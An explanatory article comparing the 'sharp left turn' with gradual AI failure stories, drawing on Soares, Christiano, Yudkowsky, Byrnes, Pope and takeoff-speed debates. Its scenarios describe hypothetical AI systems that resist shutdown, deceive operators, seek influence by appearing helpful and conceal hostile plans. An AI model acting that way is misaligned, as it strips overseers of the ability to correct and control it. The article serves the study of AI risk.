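# The sharp left turn as an objection to gradual AI failure stories

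## Gradual failure stories and the objection to them

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system's capabilities grow rapidly and broadly, and its earlier alignment stops holding. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, named it in 2022. The idea mainly challenges people who expect AI to go wrong slowly, if it goes wrong at all. In a gradual failure story, humans lose control over a period of years, through many deployed systems, without a decisive jump by any one of them. If Soares is right, that slow decline may never happen, and a long record of well-behaved systems would be poor evidence of how the next one will behave.

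### Training, capabilities and alignment

A modern general-purpose AI system is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple connected units, with a strength, or weight, on each connection. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's measured error on a very large number of examples. Developers choose the data and the measure of error, but they do not write the system's abilities as rules or choose what the weights come to represent. They still understand the inner workings of the finished model poorly.

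A system's capabilities are what it is able to do, whatever it is trying to do. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers or users intend. A system can be strong in either one and weak in the other.

Generalization means performing in a certain way in situations unlike those in training. A model trained on enough English romantic poetry can recognise and write new poems in that style, which takes a small degree of generalization. A difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now faces is called a distribution shift, and larger shifts make generalization harder. Capabilities and alignment both have to generalize, but one may do so without the other. Suppose an assistant learns, on practice computers, to manage files and to ask before deleting any. On a company's live servers, it might still manage files well but delete some without asking.

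### Christiano's story in two parts

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote the best-known gradual failure story, *What failure looks like* (2019). He offered it as a replacement for the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, which he thought was probably wrong. In that picture, a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else.

Part I is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and soon. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, but there is no such measure for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice. Christiano lists other pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies, which makes the measurable goal in each pair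 much easier to reach but helps far less with the other. Christiano describes a society-wide problem similar to what AI developers call reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

At first the measures work well enough. Companies earn profits by giving consumers something of value, and police forces reduce complaints by policing. Later, easier ways of improving the numbers take over. Companies manipulate consumers and capture regulators, and police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. People notice some of this, improve the measures and add restrictions. But the arrangement grows more complex until repairing the measures is too hard for human reasoning, and people hand that job, too, to systems that pursue measurable targets by trial and error. A state that sharply slows this process falls behind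 its rivals economically and militarily. Meanwhile many people really are getting richer, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a point at which people agree that a failure has occurred.

Part II adds systems that seek influence. Training in effect searches through many possible policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. Once some of these policies include a detailed understanding of the world, any of them that seek influence will score well too, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence later. Christiano does not know how often training would find such a policy. Many goals would make influence useful, while the intended goal is very specific, which suggests that it would happen often. But training modifies successful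 policies a little at a time, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Influence-seeking behavior is difficult to remove once it has emerged. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. So influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, and institutions come to depend on them. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and disappears. Then a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few automated systems to go wrong. The disturbance pushes others further from their training conditions, they fail too, and society cannot recover. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.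 It could happen undramatically, for example if military leaders issued an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

The scenario in Part II ends abruptly, so "gradual" describes how dependence on AI builds up and not necessarily how control ends. Alignment also fails to generalize in this scenario, because systems that behaved as intended stop doing so when their circumstances change. A shock to a world full of AI systems triggers this failure, whereas in Soares's sharp left turn the trigger is a leap in one system's abilities.

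Christiano's gradual story was conditional on the pace of progress from the beginning. It requires reasonably broad deployment of AI, which he thought less likely the faster AI progressed. If AI capabilities grew rapidly enough (a fast takeoff), his expectations would move back toward the caricature he had started by rejecting. The underlying problems would be much the same, but they would play out inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

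### Disempowerment without scheming

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent version without influence-seekers. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves only in increments and no AI system plots to gain power. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which are easy to overlook because they have never been missing.

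In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink, and most people have less power to shape the economy as consumers. For states, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and can listen to them less. A government that lived on taxing AI profits, with automated police and soldiers, could ignore its citizens even more easily. In culture, ideas that ruin the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities, but this check weakens once AI systems can produce ideas and pass them on without human hosts.

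Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice and resist by arguing that each remedy depends on another system under the same pressure. If the state uses AI-generated wealth to replace its citizens' lost income, they come to depend on the state while it no longer depends on their taxes. Companies and countries that insist on keeping humans in charge fall behind those that don't.

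Kulveit and colleagues extend the word "alignment" to economies and states, where it means how well the system satisfies what humans want. In the narrower sense, every AI system in their story could be aligned, following its instructions faithfully while society drifts away from what humans want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that enough disruption can make humans lose control even if no AI gains it. The story Kulveit and colleagues tell is thus close to Christiano's Part I and doesn't depend on Part II.

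### What the gradual stories assume

The most obvious assumption in gradual failure stories is broad deployment. The harm comes from great numbers of AI systems in companies, ministries and armies, so those systems have to be in place before a more dramatic event decides the outcome. The stories also assume that the change lasts years, because budgets, laws and habits take that long to adjust to a new kind of worker.

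Gradual failure stories also assume, less obviously, that at least some failures show at small scale first. Christiano expects them to, though he warns that a society good at fixing small failures may get no medium-sized warning before the large one. Kulveit and colleagues want to track the decline using measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. This tracking is useful only if the decline is slow enough for someone to read the figures and act.

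Gradual failure stories arguably also assume that opposition stays weak. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes the risks worse. On this reading, both accounts show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful resistance. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do explain why they expect resistance to fail, but it identifies a real weak point. If Jedlička is right, social conflict could interrupt the slide. The sharp left turn would also interrupt it, but through the technology.

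### The sharp left turn

Soares made the claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which he posted on the forum LessWrong in June and on MIRI's blog in July. He guesses that some team will eventually have an AI that generalizes very well, very far outside its training distribution. In this scenario, the AI masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. As its capabilities leap forward, its alignment turns out to be shallow and does not generalize with them.

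He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in many games and simulations to pursue objectives stated in English. As practice for accepting shutdown, the systems learn to let certain characters remove them from a game. They also learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. What it learned about accurate thinking, such as not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, carries over to the new conditions, but its acceptance of shutdown doesn't. It starts to avoid being switched off and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

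Every measurement at OpenMind was good just before the turn, which makes this an objection to gradual failure stories and not merely a rival to them. Soares expects real systems, too, to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating "a false sense of security." *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports something like this improvement. Models have become more aligned across multiple measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. But an optimist would have predicted the same trend, so it does not favor either view. Soares admits that people who doubt his view now may, inconveniently, go on doubting it until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems passing certain thresholds of capability without a turn, although he does not specify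 the thresholds in advance.

Much of the thinking behind the objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists many reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, to kill everyone. It argues that developers cannot let a system do lethal things and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its alignment survives a large distribution shift to dangerous ones. Fast gains in capability may then break many of the conditions that alignment depended on, all at about the same time. Some problems, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is, may not arise until capabilities are high. Yudkowsky summarizes the argument as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He also stresses that nobody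 gets a second try after a failure that kills everyone. Small early failures therefore help only if their lessons still apply to the far more capable system.

Both men argue from human evolution. They treat natural selection as an outer optimizer, a search process that produced an inner optimizer, the human brain, which does its own learning and planning. Although selection favoured success in passing on one's genes, including copies carried by relatives (inclusive genetic fitness), it produced a species that invented contraception.

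The sharp left turn differs from fast takeoff, which refers only to speed. If capabilities grew very quickly but alignment held, that would be a fast takeoff without a sharp left turn. Christiano's caveat is about speed in this sense. Soares adds the claim that the gain in capability itself undoes the alignment. The sharp left turn also differs from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. Soares accepts that recursive self-improvement could cause a sharp left turn, but notes that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

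It is less clear whether a sharp left turn has to be sudden. The word "sharp" suggests a discontinuity, which is a gain much larger than the earlier trend on the same measure would predict. But LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines the scenario only by what generalizes and what does not, and doesn't mention speed. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and two colleagues (2022), all then at the AI company DeepMind, made the choice about suddenness explicit by splitting the scenario into numbered claims and marking two of them as optional.

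| Claim | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities generalize far: an AI system performs well in many new domains, without training or tuning for them | Required |
| 1a | Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time | Optional |
| 1b | Capabilities generalize in a discrete transition, not continuously | Optional |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition, and qualitatively different ones are necessary | Required |
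| 3 | Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or align the system, because they notice too late or make too little progress in time | Required |

The scenario is dangerous even without claims 1a and 1b, but they matter more to an objection to gradual failure stories. If claims 1, 2 and 3 all came true over ten years, at roughly the same pace in many companies' systems, the outcome might look much like Christiano's Part II, with broad deployment, scattered failures along the way and a loss of control at the end. Claim 1b removes the time and most of the warnings. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that it could come true through an overhang, which is unused potential that one missing ingredient can release quickly. Claim 1a matters because humans and other AI systems would still have the advantage in every other field over a system that leapt ahead only in chemistry.

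The table also leaves out Soares's premise that nobody else has an AI almost as good that could keep the leading one in check. Some people he talks to object that a larger body, such as a state, would by then have a somewhat weaker system of its own. He answers that the arrival of humans put a sharp bend in the curves for things like airspeed and cargo capacity, which no other animal had come close to matching. He mentions several replies to this, including that culture may have been a one-time invention, and declines to argue the matter further.

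## How one system's capabilities could generalize suddenly

Soares expects some future system to master fields that nobody trained it in, even though AI systems usually do best at tasks they were trained on. His explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", like a hollow in the ground where balls released from many different points all roll to the same bottom.

### The attractor well

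Soares argues that many different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Writing software, playing strategy games and predicting chemical reactions have little in common, but in all of them it helps to notice when a guess has failed and to plan several steps ahead. Soares thinks such lessons apply widely because they share a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out bags of apples. On this view, a system that is trained far enough acquires the general skill instead of a separate trick for each task, and the skill then works in fields outside its training. Soares doesn't think the system has to come close to ideal reasoning for this to happen, since humans are far from ideal reasoners and still outdo chimpanzees at an enormous variety of things.

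Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* describes how training pushes a system toward accurate thinking, whatever the subject. A model with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which count as errors in training, and gradient descent corrects them.

The argument supports a claim about where a system ends up better than a claim about how fast it gets there. Capabilities could generalize gradually, and Soares does not estimate how much training it would take before the change becomes rapid, if it ever does. Some transfer of the kind he describes does occur. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that many recent advances came from general-purpose large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, without special mathematical training. But these models' general training data already included a vast amount of mathematics,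 so the field was not new to them.

### Learning outside gradient descent

Gradient descent changes a model's weights a little at a time, which limits how fast training alone can add abilities. Krakovna and colleagues therefore looked for ways a system could do cognitive work outside gradient descent, as human culture does outside genetic evolution. Some of their candidates come from Christiano. A system might search through options internally, have its ideas compete, reason about how to think better, or give parts of a problem to subordinate AI agents. It might also write documents for later use, or try different prompts on itself until one improves its performance.

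Gradient descent could also happen to produce a general method of learning. A model might at first rely on separate rules of thumb for each kind of task. If training then produced a method that works out the right rules for any task, that method would replace the rules of thumb, and the model would start learning much faster.

Adding memory could also cause a sudden jump in capabilities. If developers give a system a way to keep what it learns, its knowledge could grow until, at some critical point, its abilities increase rapidly. Restricting the memory might not prevent this, because what the system writes can spread into the world and later return to it as input. Krakovna and colleagues also imagine an input, such as an explanation of step-by-step reasoning in some field, that lets the system do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's worth.

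Several of these ideas were speculative in 2022 and are now standard practice. AI systems reason in writing before they answer, keep notes and divide work among agents. These changes made AI much more capable, but none has yet put one system far ahead of all others.

The overhang is the mechanism most likely to make a gain sudden. Many skills improve continuously but are of little use until the system gains one more. Suppose a job needs ten skills and fails if any one fails. A system that gets each of nine skills right 95% of the time, and the tenth 5% of the time, will finish about 3% of its jobs if the failures are independent. If the tenth skill improves to 95%, the system will finish about 60%.

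Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the missing skill might be situational awareness, a system's understanding of its place in the world, including how its training and deployment work. A system that could already plan well could then make plans about its own circumstances. They compare this to how a few worked examples in a prompt can bring out an ability a model already had, without changing its weights. A better way of learning from poor-quality data could also bring out unused potential.

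An overhang can therefore produce a jump in finished work even when nine of the ten skills hardly change. But if the tenth skill improves slowly, the number of finished jobs also rises slowly, and anyone who tests the skills separately can see which one is the bottleneck. The jump would be a surprise only if the tenth skill improved quickly and nobody was measuring it.

### Byrnes's missing ingredients

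Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that the decisive missing step would be open-ended autonomous learning. A system that learned this way would generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without limit or outside help.

His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. A chess simulator that could detect checkmate provided perfect information about who had won, so the longer AlphaZero trained, the better its weights became. Human mathematicians can do something similar. A group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

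Byrnes breaks this process into generation, selection and accumulation. LLMs are clearly good at generating ideas and passing them on, and he agrees that this alone is a big deal, particularly when a human does the selecting. But a system that also selects the good ideas itself and keeps building on them could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge.

Ideas can be selected by experiment, which means trying them and seeing what happens, or by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Natural selection relies entirely on experiment, so it needs an extraordinary amount of trial and error. Mathematicians built their subject with discernment, long before proof-checking software existed. Discernment can also improve without an external source of correct answers, since people who think about mathematics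 for years get better at telling which ideas are promising.

Most research combines experiment and discernment, but Byrnes regards discernment as scarcer. Scientists need it to judge which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and some make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds that the data he needs have already been published but were analysed poorly. He imagines a cynic replying that the fields that depend on discernment, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years, and he concedes "a kernel of truth in that". The concession is larger than he seems to think, because if human discernment achieves little without experiments, an AI's might not achieve much either.

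In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public AI models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could often tell that an idea made no sense, but they could not build up a lasting store of such corrections. A person who spots a mistake can drop the false belief for good, and a scientific community removes it from the next edition of the textbook. An LLM could apply the correction only within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, because its weights did not change until developers trained it again.

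Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the transition from systems without this kind of learning to systems with it, however long that takes. The transition could happen within a single training run, if someone starts one with a better method and the system's abilities keep rising. He would bet on something more gradual, though, and suggests it might take a couple of years, which he cynically expects people to waste. Two years would give companies time to deploy intermediate systems and see some of them fail, as in Christiano's story, but would probably be too short for the slow changes in economies and states that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

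### Pope's loop and where it stalls

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks this sort of learning has a simple mechanism with a built-in limit. A system can teach itself, in his view, if it is better at recognizing good output than at producing it. He set out the steps in a long comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critique by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz:

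1. Train a model on some data. Samples of its output will then show roughly the range of ability found in the data.
2. Score many samples with a classifier, which can be anything that tells better output from worse: another model, a human judge, or a computer that runs each sample as a program and checks the result.
3. Collect the samples that score well into a new dataset.
4. Train a new model on that dataset, and repeat. If the classifier was itself made from the old model, make a new one from the new model, which may improve it too.

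The loop keeps improving the model's abilities as long as higher scores mean better output. Pope argues that in most fields this eventually stops being true. Suppose that 2% of a model's essays on economic policy are insightful and another 2% only sound insightful. A judge who can't tell the two kinds apart passes both. The first round of selection helps a lot, because half of the selected essays are insightful, compared with 2% of the originals, but further rounds teach the model to impress the judge.

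Chess is an extreme exception because its rules always determine who won. Pure mathematics is another because it is easy to build a reliable checker for formal proofs. There is no comparable way to check results for scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies. Pope remarks that the world would look extremely different if there were.

Byrnes objects that this leaves out how human discernment improves by itself, but Pope's fourth step does allow the judge to improve along with the model. They disagree instead over how long the judge can keep improving without correction from outside the loop. Their views on LLMs are fairly close. In the comments on Pope's original 2023 post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Byrnes predicted that an LLM retraining endlessly on its own output would "rapidly go off the rails". He expected stable autonomous learning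 to arrive eventually, perhaps through a new kind of system.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes two ways a fast takeoff could still happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they could seek out training data that give them useful abilities. To improve at bioengineering, for example, an AI might gather and analyse biological data in a very fast cycle.

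He argues that neither route leads to a sharp left turn by itself. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than anything before it. Researchers can already experiment with small versions of both. He also sees no reason to expect an AI to suddenly become more general without training data that cover more fields; an AI that gathers biological data, for example, mainly gets better at biology.

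Byrnes replied in the comments that autonomous learning would be a third route, and that these reassurances might not apply to it. AlphaZero was one of the first programs of its type to work, and it reached superhuman play from scratch in days. A working method of autonomous learning would also apply across fields instead of in only one.

Another commenter answered that a sudden, large improvement in any learning algorithm would produce a fast takeoff, but saw no particular reason to expect autonomous learning to improve suddenly. Early versions already existed, and they used computing power less efficiently than ordinary training on human text. The commenter expected them to improve gradually, like everything else in the field. AlphaZero's few days of training are weaker evidence of sudden improvement than they seem, because the rules of chess already provided a perfect way to judge who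 won.

Still, a skill that improves gradually could have sudden effects once it passes a threshold. One commenter imagined two uploaded copies of himself, aged 12 and 19, each with a thousand years to read the internet. The younger would probably produce nothing useful, but the older might produce a great deal because he would know enough to choose good reading and connect what he read. An AI that crossed such a threshold would already have most of human writing available to it, which would be the kind of overhang Krakovna and colleagues describe.

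The need to run experiments would slow any of these routes down. Another commenter imagines an AI that picks its next experiment in an hour and has a 75% chance of success, while a human expert takes a week and has a 50% chance. If each experiment runs for three weeks, the AI is only about twice as productive. Choosing experiments better would reduce the number needed, but not the time each one takes to run.

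### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

In his January 2025 review, Byrnes noted that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. He explained that this could change because proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check every step of a formal proof, can give an AI automatic feedback in mathematics, as the checkmate detector did in chess.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes modest early results from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried on 67 math problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert who spent enough time might have obtained any one of the results.

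By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing much more. OpenAI used an internal model to work on problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade, and published solutions to ten. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that each solution cost less than $2,000 and that OpenAI released Lean versions. He points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

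Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) appeared about ten days later. A staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but while trying it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

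These results fit what both Byrnes and Pope had said about mathematics, so they do little to decide between the two views. But they show how fast a field can move once reliable checking is available. AlphaEvolve had made small improvements by May 2025, and Claude's new bound came little more than a year later, in August 2026. The intermediate steps were public, however, and at least two companies had systems at a similar level in the same month. So far, mathematics has not followed Soares's scenario, in which one team's AI pulls away from everyone else's.

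It is harder to say whether the systems were doing what Byrnes means by autonomous learning. We can't tell from a finished proof whether the model updated its weights as it worked or only reasoned at length with the weights it already had. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't judge, as a mathematician would, whether a theorem is interesting or a new definition will be useful. In August, people at OpenAI and Anthropic still chose the problems, although Claude's advance was on a problem neighbouring the one it had been given.

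Originality is another possible test. In May 2026, Castelvecchi found that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. Scientific American reported that one OpenAI proof combined methods humans had tried before. It also quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland's guess that many supposedly hard problems have easy solutions that experts missed because the problems' reputation put them off. Claude's August result fits that description less well. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* (2026), the number theorist James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and seemed to have got one.

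Byrnes had set a more demanding standard by then. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded early in 2026 by the podcaster Liron Shapira, he withdrew his earlier claim that LLMs would "plateau" and said that, if forced to guess in advance, he would have underestimated them. He allowed that an LLM might invent an important mathematical concept if all the ingredients were at hand, but he doubted that it could hold on to the concept for months and build further concepts on it while its weights stayed fixed. He still expected a new kind of AI that could keep updating its weights with good new knowledge.

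Byrnes defended this view in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) and in the discussion below it. He thinks that a data centre full of human geniuses, sealed for the equivalent of a hundred years, would produce entirely new sciences, but that LLMs relying on long context windows would not. As a test, he proposes training an LLM on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting textbooks on the subject into its context window. He strongly predicts that the LLM could not solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks.

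Byrnes's reason is that an LLM produces each word or part of a word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and the ideas of linear algebra build on each other in a chain too long to understand in one pass. A human student gets around this because her brain changes as she studies. One commenter replied that an LLM can write explanations to itself, so that later passes start from a partly worked-out version of the subject, and that training could make it better at this. Byrnes answered that such notes are no different from more pages of textbook. Nobody had run the experiment at the time.

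People in the industry also disagree about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

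Outside mathematics, the clearest acceleration is in finding software vulnerabilities, where checking is also fairly easy. Someone who suspects a flaw in a program can usually test for it by running the program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that reports of vulnerabilities rose dramatically in 2026, in projects including cURL, OpenSSL and Firefox. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

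There is less evidence from fields without a checker, and it is older. Byrnes mentions hearing that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason on problems with known answers, improved on new science problems but got slightly worse at poetry. He also argues that progress in programming is a poor guide to progress in other fields, because AI companies put so much money into specialized data and training tasks for it. If he is right, we can't use AI's rate of progress in mathematics and programming to predict how fast it would improve at military strategy or running a company, where one system would need to excel to threaten everyone else.

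One route to a fast takeoff may not need Byrnes's kind of learning. The commenter who disputed his linear algebra test also argued that AI research still has plenty of improvements left that require hardly any new concepts. An AI that knew the existing methods well could find these improvements, and other AI systems might then build the first system able to learn without limit.

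## What smooth economic and benchmark trends can rule out

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, many people would expect the change to show up in economic figures and test scores well before any single system became decisive. Most of these measures have followed fairly smooth curves so far. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about what can be inferred from such curves, in a long exchange that MIRI later published. Neither persuaded the other, but the exchange shows where they disagree, and some of what they discussed has since happened.

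### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Christiano's side of the argument goes back to his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of roughly 3% a year. A four-year doubling needs 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano is therefore predicting several years of growth far beyond anything the world economy has managed, followed by even faster growth.

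He reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would still be very useful, so companies would use it and the economy would grow faster. He thinks this argument has a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

A slow takeoff in this sense could still feel very fast. Christiano later described a simple case in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. Over four years, AI's output rises from about 1% of human output to 100%, which doubles world output. In the fifth year, AI's output grows to three times human output, and world output doubles within a single year for the first time. Because a four-year doubling came first, this counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI went from negligible to dominant in five years.

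Now suppose that AI output quadruples every year while human output stays the same. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces half as much as humans do. World output has grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Yet AI output follows a smooth curve in both cases, so we can use the definition to separate faster takeoffs from slower ones, but not to tell whether anything jumped.

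Alexander makes a similar point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), where he compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still steep. The model he discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, and later at 40–50%.

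Economic history offers his rule some support. For the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which world output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. The years after 1300 come close, because output doubled within 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200. But it had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so this is not strictly an exception. Kokotajlo has nevertheless argued that economic growth is a poor measure of AI takeoff, because humans could lose the ability to change the outcome before growth accelerates.

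### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky accepts that world output is smooth, and he expects it to stay smooth until very near the end of the world. It adds up so many products that a huge change in one hardly moves the total. Regulation also keeps many useful inventions off the market for years. He suggests that a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, and the world might end before regulators approved it. A system powerful enough to end human control would not need their approval, so in his view it would bypass the economy that GDP measures, and GDP would give no warning.

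He also rejects the idea that a technology with most of the necessary parts will have most of the effect. No cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. An AI that could hide 95% of a hostile plan from its operators would have good reason to wait, and might act once it could hide all of it. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its skill at concealment improved gradually.

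Yudkowsky's most important example is feedback. Suppose that each improvement to an AI enables it to make *k* further improvements, on average. If *k* is below 1, a single human improvement eventually leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including itself. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky compares this with a nuclear pile, which behaves completely differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999.

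The comparison leaves out how long each round takes. In a nuclear pile, a round takes a small fraction of a second. If a round of AI research took a month and *k* were 1.1, the number of improvements per month would take about seven months to double. That is fast, but people would have time to notice it. Shorter rounds would make the growth more sudden, but AI systems still have to train and test new models, which takes time.

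Christiano's own answer is that AI improves continuously even at the task of improving AI. If some system could transform itself in two hours, there should have been an earlier one that could do it in two years, and he expects the two to arrive years apart. AI should then take over AI research at about the point where it works as fast as human researchers do. A commenter on the exchange suggested a simple model of this:

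*dA/dt = h + rA*

Here *A* is the quality of AI, *h* is the rate at which humans improve it, and *rA* is the rate at which it improves itself. Quality at first rises almost in a straight line, because *h* is much larger than *rA*. Later it rises exponentially. When *rA* reaches *h*, the AI's contribution starts to overtake the human one, and progress is twice as fast as humans alone would make it. Christiano expects somewhat steeper growth than this. He imagines AI's output doubling in a year while humans do most of the work, then in six months, then in three. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure AI progress on a single scale.

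They also disagree about how often technologies cross critical thresholds. Christiano thinks that big jumps are rare, and that they become rarer as a technology becomes more valuable and more people compete to improve it. Another commenter put the idea in a form that is easier to test: the more effort people put into improving some measure, the more one can rely on its trend to continue. (The two men also argued at length about chimpanzees and humans, where Christiano holds that evolution jumped only on measures it wasn't selecting for.)

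The game of Go is an awkward case for Christiano. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and later versions were much stronger. Christiano first estimated that the best of them was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then settled on ten after working through the ratings. He attributes the jump to the change from small teams to a large company with far more computing power, which can happen only once in any field. By the time AI could transform the world, he expects companies to have spent so much on it that no small group could pull so far ahead.

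Yudkowsky replies that heavy spending in a field doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried the right thing. Plenty of people were investing in better transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and the first dangerous AI might likewise be an odd prototype outside the main line of investment. This worry is reasonable in a field where a few new ideas matter a lot. It is less convincing if AI progress comes mostly from larger models and many small improvements, as Christiano describes it.

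Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter with bets but had little success in September. Each thought his view already fitted the ordinary trends, so they kept making the same predictions for the next few years. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky said events keep surprising gradualists but would not say in advance which events would surprise them. The complaint is fair. If someone expects smooth trends until the last few months, smooth trends before then don't refute their view, but they don't earn it any credit either.

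Later that autumn they did find one clear difference. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, but the question was about when AI would reach a milestone and did not directly test whether its capabilities would jump.

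### A thousand steps in a row

Much of the disagreement is about which measure to look at. Alexander imagines an AI whose intelligence starts at 0.1 points and triples every year, while people can only observe it indirectly. In the year its intelligence goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a slight benchmark improvement, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Anyone who later found the right measure would see the same growth rate throughout.

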